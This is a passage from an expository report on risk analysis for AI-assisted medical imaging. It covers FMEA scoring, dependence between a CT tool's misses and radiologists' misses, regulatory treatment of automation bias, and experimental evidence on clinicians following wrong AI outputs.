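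The FDA discusses automation bias under this last criterion, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley's analysis of the 6 January version, which the FDA replaced on 29 January. Cooley also notes that the FDA is still concerned about time-critical recommendations, which may leave a clinician little time to check the reasoning. In one of the FDA's examples, software can avoid active oversight if it predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

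Cooley calls the FDA's reference to automation bias controversial. Doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aerospace institute before smartphones were common. That is weak support for a rule about doctors, although the article's age doesn't show that doctors check recommendations carefully.

The exemption also depends on what the maker intends, not on what users do. Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A tired doctor may still accept a wrong recommendation without reviewing the reasons for it. This is the same behaviour as in row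 4, but the maker would not have to submit a URRA that covers it.

Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14, on human oversight, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on output too much. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of this tendency. Over-reliance is therefore a design concern even when nobody has misused the system. Awareness is a modest goal, though, because a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still review a scan too quickly.

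Under the Act as adopted, these two articles were to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk AI systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, at the latest.

ISO/TS 24971-2 gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. Starting from ISO 14971 is useful for the CT tool because the standard covers hazards in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A team can therefore analyse what happens when a reader follows a wrong output before anyone decides whether the reader was at fault.

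## Scoring a row when the human is also the safeguard

Once the table is filled in, the team has to decide which rows to work on first. In a hardware FMEA, it can rank them by RPN, the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores. In the circuit board example, occurrence depends on the board, while detection depends on something separate, such as a technician or a monitoring circuit, that should work equally well whether or not the board has failed.

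The radiologist who uses the CT tool is the safeguard in a row about the tool missing a bleed, so the detection score depends on how well they read the scan. In a row about reading errors, the same radiologist is the source of the failure. The tool's output also affects how carefully they look, so neither row's score is a fixed property of the person.

### A scored example from nuclear medicine

The FMEA in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) contains both kinds of row. It covers a simplified workflow in which software looks for tumours on PET/CT scans, and physicians then interpret the output and decide on treatment. The scoring method comes from radiation oncology and uses scales from 1 to 10, where a high detection score means an error is hard to notice.

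| Failure mode | Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty model prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Faulty data interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty data interpretation | Suboptimal reading conditions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
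| Faulty data interpretation | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

The non-robust model gets the worst detection score, 10, because the software could miss a tumour without anyone noticing. Teams that use this method leave existing checks out of the first round of scoring to avoid bias, so the 10 includes almost no allowance for physicians catching the error. The 3 for improper input does include an allowance for human detection, because Mercolli and colleagues expect the output to be fairly easy to recognise as faulty, which helps only if a person looks at it.

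The second round takes fuller account of the physicians. In the paper's fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause harm, a model error leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to recognise it. Mercolli and colleagues suggest measures such as better training, enough time for interpretation and sign-off by two people. If these work, the team can lower the model's detection score. Lowering it from 10 to 2, for example, would cut the RPN from 240 to 48 without any change to the model.

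The model has to make an error and the physicians have to miss it, so the logic of the fault tree is sound. The protection physicians provide depends on how often they miss the model's errors. A team that bases the score on physicians' general accuracy could be far too optimistic.

The last row of the table does connect the two failures, since it lists faulty AI output as a cause of faulty interpretation. But its scores are hard to reconcile with the others. The detection score of 2 means a misreading caused by the model is easier to notice than an ordinary human error, which scores 4. The opposite seems at least as likely, because a colleague has less reason to look again when the physician and the software agree. The occurrence score of 6 is also puzzling, because faulty outputs can't mislead physicians more often than they occur, and none of the three causes of faulty output scores above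 3.

The paper does not explain either score. The 6 might be meant to reflect the share of faulty outputs that mislead physicians. That share would be useful to know, but the scale isn't designed to measure it. An occurrence score of 10 covers every frequency above 5%, so a physician who followed one faulty output in ten would score the same as one who followed them all.

When a physician overlooks a model error, the lapse appears as a detection failure in one row and as an interpretation error in another. If the hospital starts requiring two people to sign off, the team has to change both rows, and nothing in the table would show that it had changed only one.

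Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data are often missing, so the scores are subjective and RPNs can vary widely. They also acknowledge that multiplying the three scores may not be meaningful.

### Noticing one's own mistake

Elahi's *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2022) provides an FMEA template for use errors and misuse, with scales from 1 to 5. On the detection scale, an effect scores 1 if it is obvious to the user without further action, 3 if the user could discover it with moderate effort, and 5 if it is not immediately visible or knowable. Because the score depends on what the user can see or find out, the person who made the error is usually the one who has to notice it.

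This works well for a pump that displays the dose a nurse has just entered. It is harder to apply to row 6 of the CT table, where a reader skims an unflagged scan and misses a bleed. A second, slower look would probably reveal the bleed, which suggests a detection score of 3. But the reader thinks the scan is clear and has no reason to look again, which suggests a 5. With a severity of 5 and an occurrence of 3, the RPN is either 45 or 75. The template puts 45 in its middle band for action and 75 in its top band, so the band depends on whether "detectable" means that the reader could find the mistake or that they will.

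The template's occurrence scale has a similar problem because it is based on how many users experience an error. A score of 2 means few users and 5 means almost all. That works for a confusing button, but nearly every radiologist will eventually miss a bleed on an unflagged scan, so row 6 could score 5 whether each of them does it once a week or once in five years.

### When the reader's misses depend on the tool's

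A new set of made-up figures shows how much the link between tool and reader can matter. Of 1,000 scans, 50 show bleeding. The tool flags 45 of those (90%) and misses five. A reader working without the tool also misses five of the 50 (10%).

If the reader's misses are independent of the tool's, the reader will miss on average 10% of the five bleeds that the tool missed, or 0.5 bleeds per 1,000 scans. But a reader who sees a blank display may look less carefully, and a bleed that is hard for the tool to find may also be hard for a person. In either case, the reader will miss more than 10% of those five.

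Analysts of nuclear power plants faced a similar problem with operators who check each other's work. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) separately analyzed the likelihood of an error and the likelihood that it goes undetected. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), also has formulas for the chance that a person fails at a task when the previous task has failed and the two are not independent.

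THERP has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one formula, which in simplified notation is:

P = a + (1 − a) × k

Here, k is the chance of failing the second task if it is independent of the first, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. For the CT tool, we can think of a as the share of unflagged scans on which the reader goes along with the blank display. On the rest, the reader misses 10% of bleeds, as they would when reading alone, so k is 0.1.

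| Level of dependence | a | THERP formula | Chance that the reader also misses the bleed | Bleeds missed by both, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 10% | 0.5 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.7 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 1.1 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 2.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5 |

The tool and the reader's unaided accuracy are the same in every row, but the number of missed bleeds varies tenfold. If the reader accepts every correct flag, the tool reduces missed bleeds from five to 0.5 at zero dependence and makes no difference at complete dependence. At high dependence, a reader who also dismissed more than 5% of the 45 correct flags would miss more bleeds with the tool than without it.

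Sign-off by two people is much weaker than it looks if the second person mostly confirms what is already on the screen. If dependence is high and the first reader misses 2.75 of the five bleeds, an independent second reader would reduce the misses to about 0.3. But if the second reader sees the same blank display and the first reader's report, and dependence is again high, both readers miss about 1.5 bleeds.

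### Choosing a level of dependence

THERP analysts choose a level of dependence by considering how closely two tasks are related in function, location and time. The radiologist checks the same scan for the same thing as the tool and sees the tool's result while reading, which points towards high dependence. But THERP is about successive human tasks, and here a program performs the first one. The criteria for choosing a level may therefore not apply, although the arithmetic still works.

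The values of a are also less well supported than their precision suggests. According to Yang and Park, the original method gave no documented basis for them, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have still used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park began to replace them, using data from students who operated a simulated nuclear reactor. They chose students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated degrees of dependence from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

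These estimates are very rough. Each comes from 12 to 16 trials, in which only one or two students failed both actions. The eight pairs also include only those where at least one student failed both actions, so pairs with little or no dependence may be missing. The results are a good reason not to assume independence, but a team couldn't use these numbers for radiologists.

A team that measures dependence for its own device should separate the part that comes from bleeds that are hard for both the tool and the reader to see from the part that comes from the tool's influence on the reader. Suppose the tool misses five bleeds, and readers who can't see its output miss two of them because those two are thin and faint. Dependence is already 33%, although the tool has influenced nobody. With the tool switched on, readers miss three of the five and dependence rises to 56%, but only the additional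 miss is due to the display.

The distinction affects which safeguard will help. Withholding the tool's result until the reader has recorded a first impression might prevent the third miss. It would not help with the other two, which need a better model or more training in spotting thin bleeds.

### Why the RPN cannot hold the result

A detection score is already conditional, because it describes how hard a failure is to notice once it has happened. A careful team could therefore account for dependence when choosing the score, but turning a probability into a rank and then multiplying ranks would still lose most of the information.

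Ranks order items without measuring the distance between them. The numerical limits for each rank in Elahi's template for hardware design make this easy to see. An occurrence of at least one in 1,000 scores 5, and each of the next three ranks covers frequencies ten times lower than the one above. The template for use errors has only verbal descriptions.

If a team used the hardware scale to score bleeds that both the tool and the reader miss, zero and low dependence would score 4. Moderate, high and complete dependence would all score 5, although complete dependence results in more than four times as many missed bleeds as moderate dependence.

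Multiplication can even reverse the order of two rows. Imagine two equally severe errors on the same hardware scales:

| | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | 500 times per million uses | 5 times per million uses |
| How often someone notices | Half the time | Never |
| Occurrence score | 4 | 2 |
| Detection score | 2 | 5 |
| Product of the two scores | 8 | 10 |
| Undetected errors per million uses | 250 | 5 |

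Error B gets the higher RPN, although error A goes undetected 50 times as often.

### Rewriting the row

The team can avoid the problem by starting each row with the state of the model's output. "Reader skims an unflagged scan" then becomes "When the tool misses a bleed, the reader reports the scan as clear." The new wording identifies the cases where the error matters, and the team can replace the occurrence and detection scores with counts and probabilities.

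Suppose the tool also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 clear scans, which is 95 scans. The chances of reader error below are assumptions for illustration:

| Scan and output | Scans per 1,000 | Reader's error | Chance of error in that state | Wrong reports per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed, no flag | 5 | Reports the scan as clear | 10% to 55% | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Bleed, flag | 45 | Dismisses the flag | 2% | 0.9 |
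| No bleed, flag | 95 | Accepts the flag | 4% | 3.8 |

The table omits the other 855 scans, which are clear and unflagged.

The scan counts come from testing the model and require no guesses about people, but they apply only if the test scans resemble those in the hospital. The chances of reader error are harder to obtain. The team could test readers on scans that the tool gets wrong or borrow rates from experiments on automation bias. Until it has that evidence, it can enter a range, as in the first row, because a single number would look more certain than it is.

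Even a wide range can help the team choose between safeguards. If dependence is high, a safeguard that reduces it to low would prevent about two missed bleeds per 1,000 scans, while sending dismissed flags to a second reader could prevent at most 0.9. If dependence is low, the first safeguard could prevent only about 0.2, and the second becomes the better choice. The team therefore needs to find out how readers behave on the tool's misses before it spends money on either.

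### The FDA's preference for severity

The FDA avoids these calculations by giving priority to severity. Its 2016 guidance quotes ISO 14971's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, but argues that severity is more meaningful for deciding which use errors to eliminate or reduce, because "probability is very difficult to determine for use errors". The FDA adds that manufacturers can't anticipate many use errors until they watch people use the device in simulations.

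The August 2026 revision appears to keep this position. According to Research Collective, the FDA's revision history lists three changes: updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of an appendix that outlined the human-factors report. The argument about probability is in the section on scope, which is not on that list. At the July briefing, FDA staff said they planned only minor updates for consistency with the new guidance.

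Many usability specialists agree with the agency. MedTech Intelligence calls risk priority numbers outdated for use errors, because engineers can run switches for weeks to study how they fail but can't estimate human error so easily. Emergo by UL argues that ranking by severity keeps a team from dismissing a potentially fatal error because someone rated it unlikely. That is a danger when the likelihood is a guess, especially if a low guess would save the manufacturer a user test.

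Measurement would be hard. The CT tool, for example, misses five bleeds per 1,000 scans, so researchers would need about 20,000 scans from ordinary work to see how readers respond to 100 misses. They could put more of the tool's misses into a simulated session, but readers who noticed several in an hour might stop trusting the blank display and read more carefully than usual.

Severity is therefore a sensible basis for deciding which tasks to test. But it is less useful for deciding what to fix first, because six of the eight rows in the CT table are tied at 5. Emergo by UL itself accepts that likelihood might determine how much effort a team puts into reducing a risk.

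Severity also can't show whether most safeguards have worked. As with the circuit board, the severity score stays the same after a design change, so row 6 would still score 5 even if recording first impressions prevented nearly all such misses.

Trade-offs between different harms are harder still. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the tool's threshold so that it misses three bleeds per 1,000 scans instead of five, but raises 190 false flags instead of 95. If readers miss 55% of the bleeds the tool misses and accept 4% of false flags, they will find about one more bleed and wrongly report bleeding on about four more clear scans.

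A missed bleed has a severity of 5 and a false report of bleeding has a severity of 4. A team that ranks by severity alone would therefore favour the lower threshold, and would do so just as strongly if the false flags rose to 500. To judge whether finding one more bleed justifies four more false reports, or 16 more, the team needs at least a rough estimate of how often readers will make each error.

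## Automation bias

Experiments on automation bias are the obvious source for estimating how often people follow wrong model outputs. Researchers have shown clinicians such outputs and counted the resulting errors. Clinicians made these errors in a few per cent of readings in some experiments and in most readings in others. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

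### Why people check less

Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they already have. *Black Box Warning* quotes this argument in a discussion of language models in medicine. A radiologist who sees a flag on a CT scan already has an answer to the question they were about to investigate, so they can stop searching early.

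*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes the same substitution and suggests that language models strengthen it, because people put less effort into forming an alternative view when a recommendation reads fluently. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that tested it directly.

People who check an output can also go wrong through anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information they receive. A radiologist might study a coloured patch for two minutes, but start by assuming it is blood and look mainly for reasons to agree.

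Experience with a good tool adds to both effects. If an AI tool is usually right, radiologists may stop verifying its outputs or trust it more than their own judgement, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely people's reliance on an AI tool follows their experience with it. In the study, 577 US adults saw a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

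Reliance fell only slightly as failures rose. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual difference was six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain some of their caution after a single failure.

They also saw every failure, whereas users of the CT tool may not. In the first example, the tool misses five bleeds per 1,000 scans, so a trainee who reads 40 scans a night will encounter a missed bleed about every five nights. If the trainee misses it too, they may not find out for weeks, if ever, and until then, as far as they know, the blank display has always been right.

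### Wrong outputs and missing ones

A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as in row 4 of the CT table, where the reader accepts a false flag. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as in row 6, where the reader skims an unflagged scan.

Clinicians have made errors of commission when using automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

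*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR* describes errors of omission in a study of mammograms. When the computer failed to mark an abnormality, a significant number of readers failed to act on it. When images were ambiguous, some readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination.

The difference matters for design because a false flag gives the reader a particular place to examine, while a missed bleed leaves the whole scan to search. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, another joint statement by radiology societies, links omission errors to rapid reading. Most of the figures that follow come from experiments in which the computer gave a wrong answer, so they are better evidence for row 4 than for row 6.

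### Counting overturned judgements

Researchers usually measure automation bias by counting *negative consultations*, in which a person makes a correct judgement alone, then changes it to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Earlier medical studies found that 6% to 11% of consultations were negative.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a real model's estimate displayed. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

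In 67 of the 560 readings with the model, the expert crossed the 25% threshold, which decides what happens to the patient, to agree with the model. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 mistakes, out of 560 readings, give the reported automation bias rate of 7%. The experts' estimates still became more accurate on average. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. A tool can therefore improve estimates overall while causing more wrong switches than right ones at the treatment threshold.

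The 7% is a share of all readings with the model, including those where a negative consultation was impossible because the model was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. If the model was wrong in, say, a quarter of the readings, the experts had at most 140 chances to be misled, and the 38 negative consultations would be at least 27% of those.

The choice of denominator can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose readers of the CT tool first judge every clear scan correctly, then accept nine of the tool's 90 false flags per 1,000 scans. A new version raises only 45 false flags, but readers trust it more and again accept nine. The usual measure gives a rate of 0.9% both times, even though the share of false flags that readers accept has doubled from 10% to 20%.

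Some of the 38 switches may have had little to do with the model. An expert who estimates 24% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later without any help. A comparison group that repeated the task without the model would show how many switches to expect from ordinary variation, but the experiment didn't include one.

Time pressure did not change the rate of negative consultations, which was 19 in 280 readings both with and without the countdown. But the estimates were further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, this is weak evidence that time pressure makes the errors larger.

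### Measuring the pull of the output

Anchoring needs a different measure because an output can influence a judgement without reversing it. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees a model estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

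Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the expert's own first estimate and the AI estimate each contributed to the final answer. The weights were 0.55 and 0.44 overall, 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it, so experts relied more on the AI estimate under time pressure.

A weight near 0.5 can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a sensible way to reduce error, and people often give advice from others too little weight. But the experts also moved towards the model's poor estimates, although less strongly. This looks more like bias, because they could not fully disregard a bad estimate once they had seen it.

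Experts with more experience relied on the model less, and those who had been more confident when working alone relied on it somewhat less. Experts who felt more confident with the model on the screen relied on it more, so a reader's confidence in the final report is a poor sign that they have checked it.

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue against treating measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance as the goal, because they often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't. Two clinicians can give a tool the same average weight even if one follows it where it performs well and the other follows it at random.

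### Experiments with planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in a 2023 experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

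| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions raising accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The radiologists were also responding to a simulated system in a study, with no patient waiting for the result.

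The same comparison problem affects *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

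The physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, first-choice accuracy on the other three would have been about 29 percentage points lower for the physicians who received flawed recommendations.

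Using ChatGPT's advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, it doesn't show how much worse physicians did with bad advice than they would have done alone.

### When the evidence contradicts the label

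In the experiments so far, clinicians had to spot a wrong output from the case itself. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians could also spot one from patients' outcomes. They treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

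The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and label | Share of patients who received the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
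|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

People who followed the label also saw less evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to judge how such patients do without the drug. Similarly, a radiologist who skims unflagged scans will rarely find the bleeds the tool missed, so they see little evidence of its errors.

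The label only partly explains the high ratings for the useless drug. People tend to overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and some physicians may have based their ratings on the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in every group. Neither explanation accounts for the gap of about 20 points between two groups with identical outcomes, so that gap is the effect of the label.

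Following the label may have been reasonable. The disease was new to the physicians, they knew nothing about how the AI system worked, and doctors learn to respect established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. But deference is a better defence of the treatment decisions than of the ratings, because by the end each physician had seen 60 outcomes and only had to report what had happened.

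In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI system's reliability, and those ratings did not predict how closely they had followed its labels. That is another reason not to test row 6 with a knowledge question. It is also a problem for research that relies on questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them primarily by asking people about it.

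### Good results and under-reliance

AI help usually improves results. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI reported positive outcomes. Most studies measured short-term task performance, and few tracked patient outcomes. Automation bias can also be present when results improve on average, since a tool that corrects 60 mistakes and causes 20 still reduces the total by 40.

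*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of brain bleeds on CT, is especially relevant to the worked example. The AI missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, but they never missed the same one. The AI wrongly flagged 12.65% of clear scans, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists.

Zero in 45 is good evidence against a large effect. If the radiologists had been missing more than about 7% of the bleeds that the AI missed, there would probably have been at least one such case. How much this reveals about automation bias depends on how closely the radiologists looked at the AI's output before reporting.

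Clinicians sometimes take longer when a tool is wrong. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, which covers software for detecting brain bleeds, includes a study in which the median reading time rose by 74 seconds for scans with false flags and by 65 seconds for scans with missed bleeds. The increase for missed bleeds is encouraging for row 6, although a hard-to-see bleed may take longer to read with or without software. The increase for false flags takes up clinicians' time even when the final report is right.

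*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians in real consultations were copying a chatbot's assessments. Physicians with and without the chatbot's help wrote almost indistinguishable notes, and their diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though it does not show what physicians would do with an occasional assessment that was wrong but convincing.

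People can also do worse by ignoring a tool that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians, some of whom had access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone, however, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

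Such losses grow as models improve. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites comparisons in which language models outperformed physicians in diagnosis, choice of tests and treatment recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* refers to recent work suggesting that the benefits of using a model are larger when physicians also receive training about AI. But the physicians in Pakistan had received such training and still followed bad advice, so a course that encourages people to use a model may increase both kinds of switch.

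### Writing the row

Two rows in the CT table, each starting with the state of the output, are better than a single row for over-reliance. One row covers false flags that the reader accepts (commission), and the other covers bleeds that both the tool and the reader miss (omission). A team can add the single row "Reader over-relies on the tool" in a minute, with a severity of 5, a critical task and perhaps a warning as the safeguard, but that row doesn't separate the two errors.

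Estimating how often the error will happen is difficult. Mercolli and colleagues gave misreadings caused by faulty AI output a single occurrence score, but the experiments suggest that no single score would stay accurate for long. When given wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones. A table can account for that difference with separate rows for trainees and consultants, since the team has already described its user groups.

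Workload is harder to record because the same trainee may have five scans waiting at eight in the evening and 40 at midnight. Time is even harder to record, because a rate the team measures in the first week comes from readers who are still wary of the tool. After a year in which the tool has nearly always been right, the rate may be higher, even though the software, the readers and the wording of the row are the same. Improving the model can also raise the rate, since it gives readers fewer reasons to doubt the output.

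The correct action is also unclear. An extra minute on each of the 815 unflagged scans would take more than 13 hours per 1,000 scans and could reveal at most five bleeds. If the tool missed only one bleed per 1,000 scans, a hospital might reasonably prefer its radiologists to spend those hours on other work. Reading an unflagged scan quickly is over-reliance only if the tool's accuracy doesn't justify the speed, and someone has to decide how many missed bleeds are acceptable before any reading time can be called an error.

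### Whether it is enough to trigger a safeguard

Defenders of the table can reply that a row doesn't need a rate, just as the FDA's ranking by severity doesn't. A row is meant to make the team notice a dangerous error, add a safeguard and test it. Row 6 served that purpose when it led the team to withhold the tool's result until the reader had recorded a first impression, a decision that didn't require knowing how many radiologists skim.

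The common safeguards against automation bias are not known to work, and their effect depends on how people respond to them. They are weaker than an interlock that prevents a pump from starting, which works whatever the error rate.

**Explanations** have the most mixed record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that a physician who can read the reasoning behind a diagnosis can check it. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 53 studies dealt with explanations or uncertainty, and 38 of them reported that visual or case-based explanations made outputs easier to interpret and improved accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered, and that some styles added to people's mental workload or led them to infer too much certainty.

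Explanations have done little to protect clinicians' accuracy when the model is systematically wrong. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. Accuracy fell to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

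In another study, described by Digital Health Insights, clinicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with an AI prediction alone and by 17.7% with an explanation from a language model, but the difference was again not significant. The explanations did make clinicians' confidence better match whether they were right. That could help them decide when to ask a colleague, even if it doesn't improve their first answer.

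**Forced first judgements** have a clearer rationale. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. This supports the safeguard in row 6, because a reader who has already searched the scan has less reason to treat a blank display as a substitute for searching.

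The safeguard is less convincing for row 4. In each of the 38 negative consultations in the pathology experiment, an expert had the right answer and gave it up. The experts had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and a reader who has just recorded an impression may hold on to it more firmly. Even so, the software needs a rule for what happens when the reader and the tool disagree.

Row 5 of the CT table already contains one such rule. To protect against dismissing true flags, it sends every dismissed flag to a second reader. This makes rejecting a false flag more work than accepting it, which encourages the error in row 4. The team could instead send a scan to a second reader whenever the first reader changes a recorded impression after seeing the output. Accepting a flag would then take as much effort as finding the bleed unaided had seemed to require. The second reader would need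 to start without seeing the tool's result.

Warnings are easy to add, and they change behaviour. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments with a simple simulated diagnosis. Participants classified 60 images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. They then classified 25 more without the AI, which tested whether they had picked up its errors.

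In the first experiment, 175 students were less likely to follow the AI's errors when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about AI errors and biases also made participants less likely to reproduce the system's errors later. A team could apply the first result to the CT tool with very little effort by displaying how many bleeds it misses instead of how many it finds.

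A warning can also make people ignore correct outputs. Suppose a warning cuts the share of false flags that readers accept from 10% to 5% but raises the share of true flags they dismiss from 2% to 6%. With 90 false flags and 95 true ones, it would prevent 4.5 wrong reports of bleeding but add 3.8 missed bleeds, which are the more serious error. A team that tested the warning only on false flags would count it as a success.

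The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. Warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones, but still more than the group without AI. The warning would have passed a validation test that compared only the warned and unwarned groups, even though participants would have done better without the AI.

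## Misread confidence scores

A general warning applies equally to every output, whereas a confidence score differs from scan to scan. It could therefore help a reader decide which flags to doubt, provided the reader knows what the number means. There are at least five ways to misread a tool's confidence:

- taking a raw score for a probability, as in row 7 of the CT table
- forgetting how rare the condition is, and so expecting most flags to be real
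- treating the threshold as a boundary between dangerous scans and safe ones
- taking confident wording as a sign of accuracy, if the tool writes text
- taking the absence of an output for a negative finding.

### From scores to outcomes

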